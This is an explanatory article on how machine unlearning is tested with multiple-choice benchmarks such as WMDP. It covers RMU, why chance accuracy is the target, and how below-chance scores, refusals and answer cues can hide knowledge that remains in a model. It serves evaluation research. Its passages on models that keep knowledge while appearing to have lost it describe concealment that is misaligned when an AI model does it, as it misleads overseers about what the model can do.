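# Chance-Level Accuracy as a Test of Machine Unlearning, and How to Set the Passing Threshold

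## Machine unlearning and the multiple-choice test used to check it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained AI model lose something it has learned without retraining it from scratch. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget chosen data and whatever the system had derived from them. Most of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and many researchers take that right to cover any model that a company trained on the data. Safety researchers later took up unlearning as a way to remove facts that could help somebody build a weapon. A large language model picks up such facts as it learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes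 next.

A developer can't delete a document from a trained model the way they would delete a row from a database. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can identify and remove the part of them that holds one document. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can instead remove the document from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning. But retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and thousands of people might ask for deletion at different times.

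Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the unwanted material. The forget set contains this material, and the retain set contains the data on which the model should perform as well as before.

There is a formal version of "roughly as if". Write A(D) for the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, S for the forget set, and U for the model after unlearning. Two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, because training involves some randomness, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires U and A(D∖S), the model retrained without S, to have the same distribution. A common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any one record can influence a result. It requires, for every set R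 of possible weights,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same inequality with A(D∖S) and U exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero the distributions coincide, and larger values permit a larger gap. Checking the condition directly would take retrained models, which is the expense that approximate unlearning was supposed to save.

### Deleting data and removing a capability

Unlearning can aim to remove particular data, such as a patient's records, or a capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen more contagious, whichever documents it came from. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes whose forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises the two circles, because the remaining data includes many other circles, but it fails on the star, because there are few other stars. This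 is the right outcome for a privacy request, since the model has lost only what the three examples added, but it is a failure if the goal was to remove the concept of a circle.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues propose "untraining" for the deletion of particular data and would keep "unlearning" for the removal of a concept or behaviour. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset and use words such as suppression, editing or obfuscation for the rest. In ordinary use, the term covers both purposes.

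How one can check the result of unlearning depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to remove particular data, one can in principle compare the result with a model retrained without that data. Removing a capability is harder to check this way, because the facts behind it may come from records that nobody has identified, and a convenient forget set can miss some of them, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Researchers who work on a large model that somebody else trained may not know whether their forget set was in its training data. So they usually test the capability directly by asking the model questions.

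A model that stops answering can do so for two quite different reasons. Under removal, the knowledge is no longer in the weights. Under suppression, it is still in the weights but does not show in the model's usual answers, and an unusual prompt or a little more training may bring it out. Deeb and Roger (2024) make removal precise in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It was 1948. Now imagine a world where the answer was 1949 and the training texts reflected that. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the weights afterwards should look the same in both worlds, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols,

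I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ stands for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights after it, Y for the correct answer, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that general knowledge gives no way of guessing, which is why the two dates lie a single year apart. (Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" more loosely, for anything that keeps content out of a model's outputs, including a filter placed around an unchanged model.)

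### From probabilities to a percentage

The questions usually have four options, one of which is correct. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reproduces a harmless example from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The question is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through the enzyme hexokinase, and (D) through a different family of transporters. The correct answer is A.

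The testing program puts the question and the four lettered options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) being the next token. Suppose it gives 0.40 to the letter A, 0.25 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over all other tokens. The program picks the most probable of the four letters, here A, and awards one point if it matches the answer key. Probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same result, because only the ranking of the four letters counts. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of questions.

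A guesser with no information about which of k options is correct picks the right one with probability 1/k. With four options, the expected accuracy, called the chance level, is therefore 25%. The guesses need not look random, since a model that always answers A also scores 25% if A is correct for a quarter of the questions.

Comparing the letters' probabilities is only one way to score the test, and the scoring rule can change the result considerably. Hugging Face ran several models on MMLU with three pieces of testing software, whose prompts also differed slightly. LLaMA-65B, a large model of that period, got 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, 63.7% when the model had to write out the letter, and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and wording together. The weaker GPT-NeoX-20B did better with complete answers,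 scoring 33.3%, compared with 26.2% and 25.6% under the two letter-based rules. The same model can therefore score near chance under one rule and clearly above it under another, which is a problem for a test whose target is chance accuracy.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) has the model write the letter because many commercial models no longer give outsiders token probabilities. A model that writes its answer can produce something other than A, B, C or D, which earns no point. In Hugging Face's cartoon example, the most likely next word is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most likely of the four. An evaluator who compares the letters' probabilities would mark the model correct, while one who reads its written answer would mark it wrong.

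### The WMDP benchmark

Research on removing dangerous knowledge mostly relies on one set of multiple-choice questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) and 408 on chemistry (WMDP-Chem). An earlier release had 4,157, and that number still appears in the announcement by the Center for AI Safety, which convened the project with Scale AI. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

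The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. They could not publish the most dangerous of that knowledge, because a public list of questions and answers about weapons would itself help an attacker. The questions instead cover material that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, which is why the name includes the word "proxy". The hope is that a model that has lost this material has also lost the dangerous knowledge.

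Li and colleagues checked this for biology using 122 questions that reviewers had removed from WMDP-Bio as too sensitive to publish. One model's accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one unlearning method, and the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones.

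Li and colleagues also think that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Unlearning research depends entirely on the inference from low scores. In the same paper, they warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, because multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks.

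### RMU, the running example

Along with the questions, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce unusually large activations in a fixed random direction when it reads hazardous text, while keeping its activations for ordinary text close to what they were. Later layers have trouble using the altered activations.

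The WMDP questions are used only to test the model after unlearning, and RMU never trains on them. For biology, its forget set is the research papers from which the question writers drew the questions. For cybersecurity, it is passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. "Forget set" can therefore mean either the texts used for unlearning or the questions used for testing, but "forget-set accuracy" always means accuracy on the questions.

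Li and colleagues tested the models by comparing their raw scores for the letters A to D, which ranks the letters in the same order as their probabilities would. The prompts contained no solved examples. They applied RMU to three openly available models, targeting biology and cybersecurity together. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
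|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr-7B was the smallest of the three models and the one on which Li and colleagues ran the most comparisons. After unlearning, its correct answers in biology fell from about 811 out of 1,273 to about 397, or 31.2%. Blind guessing would give about 318 on average. Li and colleagues describe the new score as near random, but they did not set a threshold for deciding whether it is near enough.

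The MMLU column shows general performance, since damaging a model is an easy way to lower its WMDP score. Three older unlearning methods, applied to the same Zephyr-7B, did worse than RMU on both WMDP and MMLU. SCRUB, the best of the three on biology, lowered WMDP-Bio only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU by seven points. SSD left WMDP-Bio at 50.2% and lowered MMLU to 40.7%. The chemistry questions serve as a control because the team chose not to unlearn chemistry. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on WMDP-Chem both before and after RMU, so the method had not simply damaged the model's ability to handle lettered options.

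The one-point loss on MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, which hides how much harmless knowledge related to its target RMU also removed. On MMLU's virology questions, which are ordinary textbook material, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, almost to chance. Its accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, but on college biology it fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

In its announcement, which describes an earlier version of the method called CUT, the Center for AI Safety claims that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from the model entirely, whereas existing safeguards only teach it to refuse. Li and colleagues are more cautious in one passage of the paper, conceding that RMU changes only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

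These models are small by 2026 standards, but the same way of testing is still in use. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU and treats WMDP as the specialised standard for hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still judges forgetting by accuracy on WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, and usefulness by accuracy on MMLU. On two larger models, it uses RMU as the only baseline and reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's as the improvement. Yoon and colleagues object that WMDP has no defined set of training data to delete and no retrained model to compare with, so in their terms it measures the suppression of a capability. WMDP results are instead compared with the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing.

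## Why the target is chance and not zero

Somebody who can't answer an open question usually gets no marks for it. A multiple-choice test gives some marks away, and a test of unlearning has to allow for them. The argument for chance as the target has three steps:

1. A model that lacks the knowledge a question asks for can only guess among the k options.
2. Guessing picks the correct option 1/k of the time on average.
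3. A model that has lost the knowledge should therefore score about 1/k.

The second step is arithmetic, but the first assumes that the wording of the questions doesn't give away the answers. If it does, a model that lacks the tested knowledge can score above 1/k.

The argument also applies only to a model that has lost the tested knowledge, and some of that knowledge may come from outside the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) examines this for WMDP by searching the texts supplied for unlearning for any word of seven or more characters from each question's correct answer, excluding very common words. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Word matching is crude, since a text can explain an answer without sharing a long word with it. Still, *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction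 of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. A method could therefore erase everything a model had learned from the cybersecurity texts and still leave its accuracy well above 25%.

### Does a score of 25% show that the knowledge is gone?

A score of 1/k doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge, though people who use the test need to infer this. With four options, a model that always answers A scores about 25% whatever it knows, and so does one that can no longer make sense of lettered options. A model could also give the answers it knows to some questions and avoid the correct answers to others, in proportions that average exactly 25%.

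If the first two steps hold, a model whose score is clearly different from 1/k has not lost the knowledge. So the test is better at showing that unlearning has failed than that it has worked. A score near chance is still evidence of removal, because models that have the knowledge and use it score much higher, as Zephyr-7B did before RMU. The evidence is weaker the more easily something other than removal could have produced the same score.

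Some claims made when WMDP came out were stronger. Alexandr Wang, founder and chief executive of Scale AI, told Time in March 2024 that a sufficiently low score makes it "very likely" that a system is safe. The article described scores of 31% in biology and 29% in cybersecurity as fairly close to chance, and said they suggested that most of the hazardous knowledge had been removed.

Wang's claim depends on several assumptions. The low score has to come from missing knowledge and not from an obstacle to expressing it. Scores on the public questions have to track knowledge of the dangerous facts that the question writers held back. The knowledge also has to be hard to restore. This is difficult to guarantee once a developer has published the weights, because an attacker could then re-teach the model with virology papers, as Time pointed out. Finally, "sufficiently low" needs a number, which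 Wang did not give. In the same article, Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, questioned the first of these assumptions. She said it is easy to test whether a model readily answers questions, but such a test may not show whether the information has really been removed. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that his team had tried several ways of recovering the knowledge and expected the method to hold up.

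### Scores below chance

Below 25%, a lower score is less reassuring, at least when the scoring rule makes the model choose an option every time. Wang's wording, which suggests that a lower score is always more reassuring, also leaves out this exception. A blind guesser gets about 30 of 120 four-option questions right, and the probability of getting two or fewer right is less than one in a trillion. Something would have to be steering the answers away from the correct option, which requires information about which option is correct.

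Someone who knows nothing about the subject can use that information. Suppose the model is always wrong. The guesser crosses out the model's choice and picks at random from the other three, which raises their expected accuracy from 25% to 33%. In general, if the model's accuracy is a, this strategy yields

(1 − a)/(k − 1),

which equals 1/k exactly when a does. The gain can be much larger if the guesser also sees how the model ranks the options. If the correct answer always comes last, picking the model's least likely option gives 100%. Both of these models score 0% on the ordinary test, though one gives away a third of the answers and the other gives away all of them. Accuracy alone therefore can't tell an evaluator how much knowledge a below-chance score conceals.

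Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory or their sight. In a forced-choice test, the examinee repeatedly chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, explain that people with a genuine impairment score at chance, while those who fake one tend to avoid the correct answer and score below chance. Blind guessing would get 10 or fewer of 50 such questions right only about once in 84,000 attempts. According to *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, civil courts use these tests, especially in cases of mild brain injury, and examiners have adapted them for defendants who claim not to remember a crime by asking about details from police reports.

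The psychologists' test is known to miss the many people who fake an impairment by deliberately answering at random. Orthey and colleagues therefore asked 73 volunteers to feign red-green colour blindness and looked for other signs of deliberate guessing. A below-chance score is strong evidence that the examinee knows the answers, but a score at chance doesn't show that they don't. The same holds for language models, even without any intention to deceive, because training that keeps lowering the probability of the correct answer can produce either score.

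If deviations on both sides of chance are evidence of knowledge, a score for unlearning should peak at chance. A commenter proposed such a score in the LessWrong discussion of scasper (2023), *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. The idea was to unlearn one of MMLU's 57 subjects at a time and to rate the result by

min((x − 1)/(0.25 − 1), x/0.25),

where x is the model's accuracy on that subject after unlearning. The score is 1 at x = 0.25 and falls in a straight line to 0 at both ends. The commenter wanted to multiply it by a second score for how well the model had kept the other subjects, so that a method couldn't do well by wrecking the model.

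The scale has faults, but they are only faults of scaling and are easy to fix. The score falls three times as steeply below chance as above it, so an accuracy of 15% scores 0.60 and one of 35% scores 0.87. A model that is always wrong scores 0, the same as one that is always right, even though it may reveal much less. Above chance, the scale also sets its zero at perfect accuracy instead of the model's original accuracy, so Zephyr-7B would have scored 0.48 on biology before any unlearning and 0.92 after RMU.

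### The "lower is better" convention

Much of the recent research uses one-sided scores instead. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a language model to invent loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, and keeps the ones that unlearn best. It measures forgetting on WMDP-Bio as 1 minus accuracy and treats higher values as better. Its best result is 0.75, which corresponds to chance accuracy of 25%, so the convention did no visible harm there. But it could harm the search, which tries 65 formulas per run and ranks them by the average of a forgetting score and a usefulness score. If those scores are 1 minus WMDP-Bio accuracy and MMLU accuracy, a formula that reduced biology accuracy to 0% would tie with one that reduced it to 25%, even if its MMLU accuracy were 25 points lower.

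In one experiment in the same paper, the convention favors a model whose answers differ more from the true ones than a retrained model's would. The models had to forget facts about invented authors, and Batorski and Swoboda measured how little the wording of the models' answers overlapped with the true ones, with higher scores meaning less overlap. A model that had never seen the facts scored 0.61, because even an answer written without knowing the facts shares some words with the correct one. EvoMU scored 1.00, which Batorski and Swoboda rank as the better result in their table.

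*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights of several models to get a better unlearned one. Its WMDP score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and lower is better. The harmonic mean of two accuracies b and c is 2bc/(b + c), which lies closer to the smaller of the two. This works when high values are good, because a method then has to do well on both subjects, but when low values are good, one very low accuracy is enough. For example, a model with 5% accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity would score 9%. Zephyr-7B got about 45% in cybersecurity before any unlearning, so this model would have kept its cybersecurity knowledge, and in biology it would be avoiding the right answers. Its score would still easily beat the best result in the paper, 25.9%.

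*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions. Its text treats values closer to 0.25 as stronger unlearning, while its results table marks lower values as better. Both rules rank the methods identically because all the accuracies in the table are between 0.26 and 0.64, and the rankings could differ only if an accuracy fell below 0.25. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) interprets an accuracy of 16.81% as a sign that unlearning had removed much of a model's ability, though that would be about eight points below chance on a four-option test. The paper then shows, by estimating the model's mastery of separate concepts, that some of the knowledge had survived.

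### FASD: below 2% accuracy and a rule against ranking the answer last

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states the case against below-chance scores more clearly than any of these papers, but reports accuracies as low as 1.67%. Its multimodal models, which take images as well as text, first learn the faces and biographies of fictitious people and then have to forget 5% of those people. According to the paper, a model that has to choose an option should not consistently rank the correct answer first or last. Consistently ranking it last would be "reversible anti-knowledge", because anyone could recover the answer by reversing the ranking.

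The Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD) method combines three kinds of training. The first lowers the probability of only the words that hold the answer, such as the name "Jasper Norwood". The pressure on each word is 2σ(βρ), where ρ is the logarithm of the word's new probability divided by its old one, β is 0.4, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The pressure starts at 1 and fades towards 0 as the word becomes less likely, so training pushes less and less towards the lowest possible probability. The second trains the model to say it doesn't know, by imitating a frozen copy of itself whose prompt states that it has no information about the person. The third preserves what the model should retain.

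On the multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people, accuracy fell from 49.17% to 1.67% for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 61.67% to 5.00% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 51.67% to 19.17% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results table marks lower scores as better. With 120 questions, a blind guesser gets 23 or fewer right about 8% of the time, so LLaVA's score is compatible with guessing. The two Qwen models got only two and six questions right, which is too few for guessing to explain. They either refused to answer, which counts as wrong, or had learned to avoid the correct option.

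Chen and colleagues ran the checks that can separate these explanations, but only on the 8B model. They asked it the same 120 questions again, told it to answer with a letter from A to D, and compared the letters' probabilities, so that refusing could not lower the score. For comparison, they ran the same test on two versions of the original model with unchanged weights. One had an instruction in its prompt to reply "I don't know", and the other had a fixed pattern added to its activations that pushed it towards refusing. All figures are percentages.

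| Model | Correct, ordinary test | Refused | Correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.67 | 0.00 | 64.17 |
| Prompt instruction to refuse | 0.00 | 100.00 | 43.33 |
| Activations pushed towards refusal | 0.00 | 92.50 | 45.83 |
| FASD | 5.00 | 70.00 | 15.83 |

The two comparison models scored zero on the ordinary test even though all their knowledge was still in the weights. If a lower score were always better, they would rank above FASD.

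For the 8B model, refusals explain most of the gap between its 5% accuracy and the 25% expected from chance. It refused 84 of the 120 questions. Of the remaining 36, it got six right, while a guesser would get nine. When it had to answer every question, it got 19 of 120 right.

Nineteen is still fewer than the 30 correct answers expected from guessing, which could mean that unlearning reversed the model's ranking of the options. Before unlearning, the model ranked the correct answer first 77 times, second 31 times, third 11 times and last once. After FASD, the counts were 19, 36, 36 and 29. Always picking the option ranked last would therefore be right 24.17% of the time, no better than guessing, so the ranking was not reversed. The best rule of this kind, always picking the option ranked second or always the one ranked third, would be right 30.0% of the time. Even if the ranks were random,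 the best of the four rules, chosen after seeing the results, would do at least that well nearly half the time.

The model's ranking of the correct answer may still be slightly skewed. Chen and colleagues test the counts for all four ranks together and find that random ranking would produce a pattern at least this uneven 9.1% of the time. The count for first place alone fits chance less well, since a blind guesser would get 19 or fewer right about 1% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues asked every question four times, with each option once at A, B, C and D, the shortfall disappeared and the average accuracy was 27.71%. A model that chose by letter alone would score exactly 25% on this test, and one that always ranked the correct answer last would score 0%. The low score in the original order is therefore probably due more to the model favouring certain letters than to it avoiding the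 right answer.

So the 8B model's 5% comes mostly from refusals. Whether the 4B model's 1.67% does too is unknown. Refusals are the more likely explanation because the 4B model refused almost all open-ended questions, but LLaVA did too and still scored 19.17% on the multiple-choice questions. Only a forced-choice test of the 4B model could settle this.

Another of the paper's results is harder to reconcile with this account. Chen and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could still be recovered by starting the 8B model's reply with "The correct answer is:". Accuracy fell to 1.67% (2 of 120), the lowest of all the prompts they tried. They take this as a sign of robustness because they think this opening bypasses refusal entirely. If it did, a score that low would be overwhelming evidence that the model was avoiding the right option. More likely, the model kept refusing after the opening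 words, but the paper doesn't report the number of refusals for this test.

The paper also defines a two-sided score, chance alignment, which is 100 when forced-choice accuracy is exactly 25% and 0 when it is at least as far from 25% as the original model's accuracy. This fixes the scaling problem in the LessWrong proposal. FASD scores 76.6 on the 8B model. The ordinary accuracy of 1.67% on the 4B model, listed as the best result in the main table, would score about 3. The choice of score matters because treating lower accuracy as better can favor a worse model. A version of FASD trained without the part that protects retained knowledge had 3.33% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 5.00% for the full method, but it refused every question about the people it was supposed to remember.

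Two results raise doubt that the 8B model has lost the knowledge, even though its forced-choice results look much like guessing. First, Chen and colleagues credit the part of their method that suppresses the answer with removing the knowledge, but that part did little by itself. When they kept it and left out the refusal training, forced-choice accuracy was 58.33%, only about six points below the original. Second, the 8B model still scored 40.00% on the benchmark's reworded questions with altered images of the same forgotten people, compared with 60.83% before unlearning. Rewording alone had not raised its score in a separate test, so the altered images may have brought the answers back.

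## What a model that never learned the material would score

Chance is the right target only if a model without the knowledge can do no better than guess, and the surest way to find out is to test such a model. The no-knowledge floor is the accuracy that a comparable model reaches if it never learned the target material. For data deletion, this is the retrained model's accuracy. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) give the basic accuracy test, which requires the unlearned model to be about as accurate as the retrained one on the forget set, the retained data and unseen test data. This test does not use 1/k, and the retrained model's score can be well above or below 1/k.

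### Photographs, classes and facts

Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs sorts pictures into ten classes and gets 95% of new pictures right. The developer deletes 500 training photographs picked at random. A model retrained on the remaining 49,500 has never seen the deleted photographs, but it has learned the same ten classes, so it should get about 475 of the 500 right. Random guessing would get about 50 right, or 10%. An unlearned model that scored 10% on the deleted photographs would have lost far more than the deletion required.

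Such a model could also reveal what its developer deleted. If it recognises nearly every dog but fails on a few particular photographs of dogs, anyone who tests it on those photographs can tell that they were treated differently. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

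Random deletion also makes a method that changes nothing look successful, because the retrained model scores almost as well as the original. Wichert and Sikdar (2024), in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, found that with randomly chosen forget sets, the unlearned model was nearly always similar to the original, so it was unclear whether it had unlearned anything. When they chose training examples with a strong influence on the model, the unlearned models clearly differed from the retrained ones.

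If the developer deletes every photograph of a dog, a retrained model's accuracy on dogs should be close to zero, which is below chance. Its training includes no examples labeled "dog", so nothing leads it to predict that label, even if the label is still on its list. A model that scores 10% would still connect some pictures with the label.

For factual questions, the floor depends on how much a model can work out without the deleted facts. In an example from *SHRED*, a model that had never seen an invented author's biography gave his birth date as August 12, 1971, when the correct date was June 9, 1951. There are so many possible dates that the floor is practically zero when the question is open-ended. With four equally plausible dates to choose from, it would be 25%. Many questions are easier to work out than a birth date, so their floors are higher.

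*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) measured how well models answer forget-set questions they were never fine-tuned on. Khan and colleagues took models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which were the forget set. For each model, they also trained a reference on only the other 900 questions. The original models answered 95% to 100% of the forget set correctly, and the references answered 77% to 85%. Khan and colleagues attribute the references' high scores to answers that a model can infer from the retained data. Knowledge from the original pretraining, which the references kept, may also have helped. A target of 25%, the chance level, would therefore have been far too low for these models.

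They then applied six unlearning methods at three strengths, which gave 234 models, and measured each model's distance from its reference as

D = |FA − FA*| + |RA − RA*|,

where FA and RA are accuracy on the forget and retain questions and the stars mark the reference's values. One method trains the model on wrong options for the forget questions. On the LLaVA model it had the lowest forget accuracy at every strength, so a table in which lower is better would always put it first. At the highest strength it was also the farthest from the reference, with D = 1.49 on the MMBench questions. The reference's two accuracies were 0.81 and 0.96, so those of the unlearned model must have added up to only about 0.28.

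Among the 170 models that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, lower forget accuracy usually meant a smaller distance from the reference model's scores, because most of them were still above the floor set by the reference. Of these models, 132 ended up closer to the reference's scores than the original model was. But 159 had moved farther from the reference in their internal activations, so a model can match the floor without resembling the reference internally.

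### Membership inference and the 50% target

Privacy researchers also use another chance-level test, which measures whether an attacker can tell that a record was once in the training data. Naderloui and colleagues describe the usual version as a game. A referee trains a model, makes it unlearn the forget set and flips a coin. The referee then picks a record from the forget set if the coin lands heads, or one the model never saw if it lands tails. The attacker queries the unlearned model about the record, looks for signs such as unusual confidence, and guesses how the coin landed. An attacker with no useful information is right 50% of the time.

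Khan and colleagues turn the result into a score, 2|BA − 0.5|, where BA is the attacker's accuracy averaged over the two kinds of record. The score is 0 at chance and rises as BA moves above or below it, which avoids the fault of the one-sided scores for multiple-choice tests. But a model that never saw the forget set can still score above 0. One of their references scored 0.19, while the original model, which had memorised the forget set, scored 0.01. A score of 0.19 means that BA was about 60% or about 40%. With only 100 forget questions and 175 for comparison, the two groups may have differed by luck. The 50% target therefore needs a retrained reference as well.

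An average close to 50% can also hide a few badly exposed records. An attacker who recognises one deleted record in ten with certainty and answers "never seen" for everything else is right only 55% of the time. Naderloui and colleagues therefore built attacks on individual records and chose records that were likely to be vulnerable. Against one unlearning method, they identified up to 54% of the deleted seven-token passages while wrongly flagging only 1% of the passages the model had never seen. At that rate of false alarms, an attacker without information would identify 1% of the deleted passages.

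Membership inference suits requests to delete particular records, but it says little about a capability.

### How an ignorant model can beat 25%

Writers of multiple-choice questions often make the correct option longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores 15 points higher than Zephyr-7B does after unlearning with RMU.

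Language models can find cues of this kind without instructions. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) in which models beat chance when given only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues repeated this on WMDP-Bio with three models, which scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions.

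All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If each had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the 405 questions is about what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza A replicates. The correct option is the longest and the only one in which the enzyme copies RNA from RNA, which can be inferred from the enzyme's name.

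O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and call the other 868 "robust". Some cues must remain, though, because subtracting the 405 from each model's total leaves options-only accuracies of 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the robust questions. Options-only scores also need careful interpretation because these models have learned biology. A model can pick the correct option because it is the longest or because it matches what the model learned about viruses, and only the length cue would still work after perfect unlearning.

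An uneven answer key also raises the score a model can get without knowing the material. If B is correct for 30% of the questions, a model that always answers B scores 30%. Rotating the options, as Chen and colleagues did, removes this advantage.

Permitted knowledge is harder to exclude. A model that knows ordinary biology may see that an option is impossible without knowing which of the others is right. If it can rule out m of the k options, its chance of a correct guess rises to

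1/(k − m),

or 33% after crossing out one of four and 50% after crossing out two. Suppose a model can rule out nothing on 40% of the questions, one option on another 40%, and two on the remaining 20%. Its expected accuracy is 33%, though it doesn't know the answer to a single question.

### Deep Ignorance: models pretrained without the material

The main experiment by O'Brien and colleagues comes close to directly measuring what a model that never learned the material would score on WMDP-Bio. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, once on ordinary data and several times on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. They replaced the removed text so that every model trained on the same amount.

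A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the WMDP-Bio forget papers to build the filter. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed between 8% and 9.5% of all documents. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion it passed the flagged documents to a second model, which restored about half of them. General ability hardly changed. MMLU accuracy was 44.9% without filtering, 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one.

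The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in per cent. For the last column, O'Brien and colleagues measured the length-corrected probability of each answer without showing the model the list of options, then took the most probable answer. This works for 1,076 of the questions.

| Training data | All questions | 405 with shortcuts | 868 robust | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
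| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |

On the full benchmark, then, models that had read almost none of the relevant literature scored about 40%. If a model can answer a share s of the questions without the target knowledge and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/k.

An accuracy of 39.9% with four options corresponds to s = 0.20, or one question in five. Removing the shortcut questions lowers the floor to about 34%, and scoring the answers separately lowers it to roughly 25%. The floor therefore depends on both the questions and the scoring rule.

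Some of the excess over 25% could be target knowledge that slipped through the filter. In a test, the list of terms caught 98% of the known papers, but facts also turn up in news articles and lectures. Two results suggest that cues explain most of the excess. The filtered models fell to chance when they couldn't compare the options, while the unfiltered model stayed 11 points above it. O'Brien and colleagues also altered the models' activations in a way they had tuned on 32 other questions. This raised multiple-choice scores but did not improve the separately scored answers. They suspect the alteration taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

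They also checked whether the filter had removed practice with the test format. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised accuracy on the robust questions by about two points for both the filtered and unfiltered models, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

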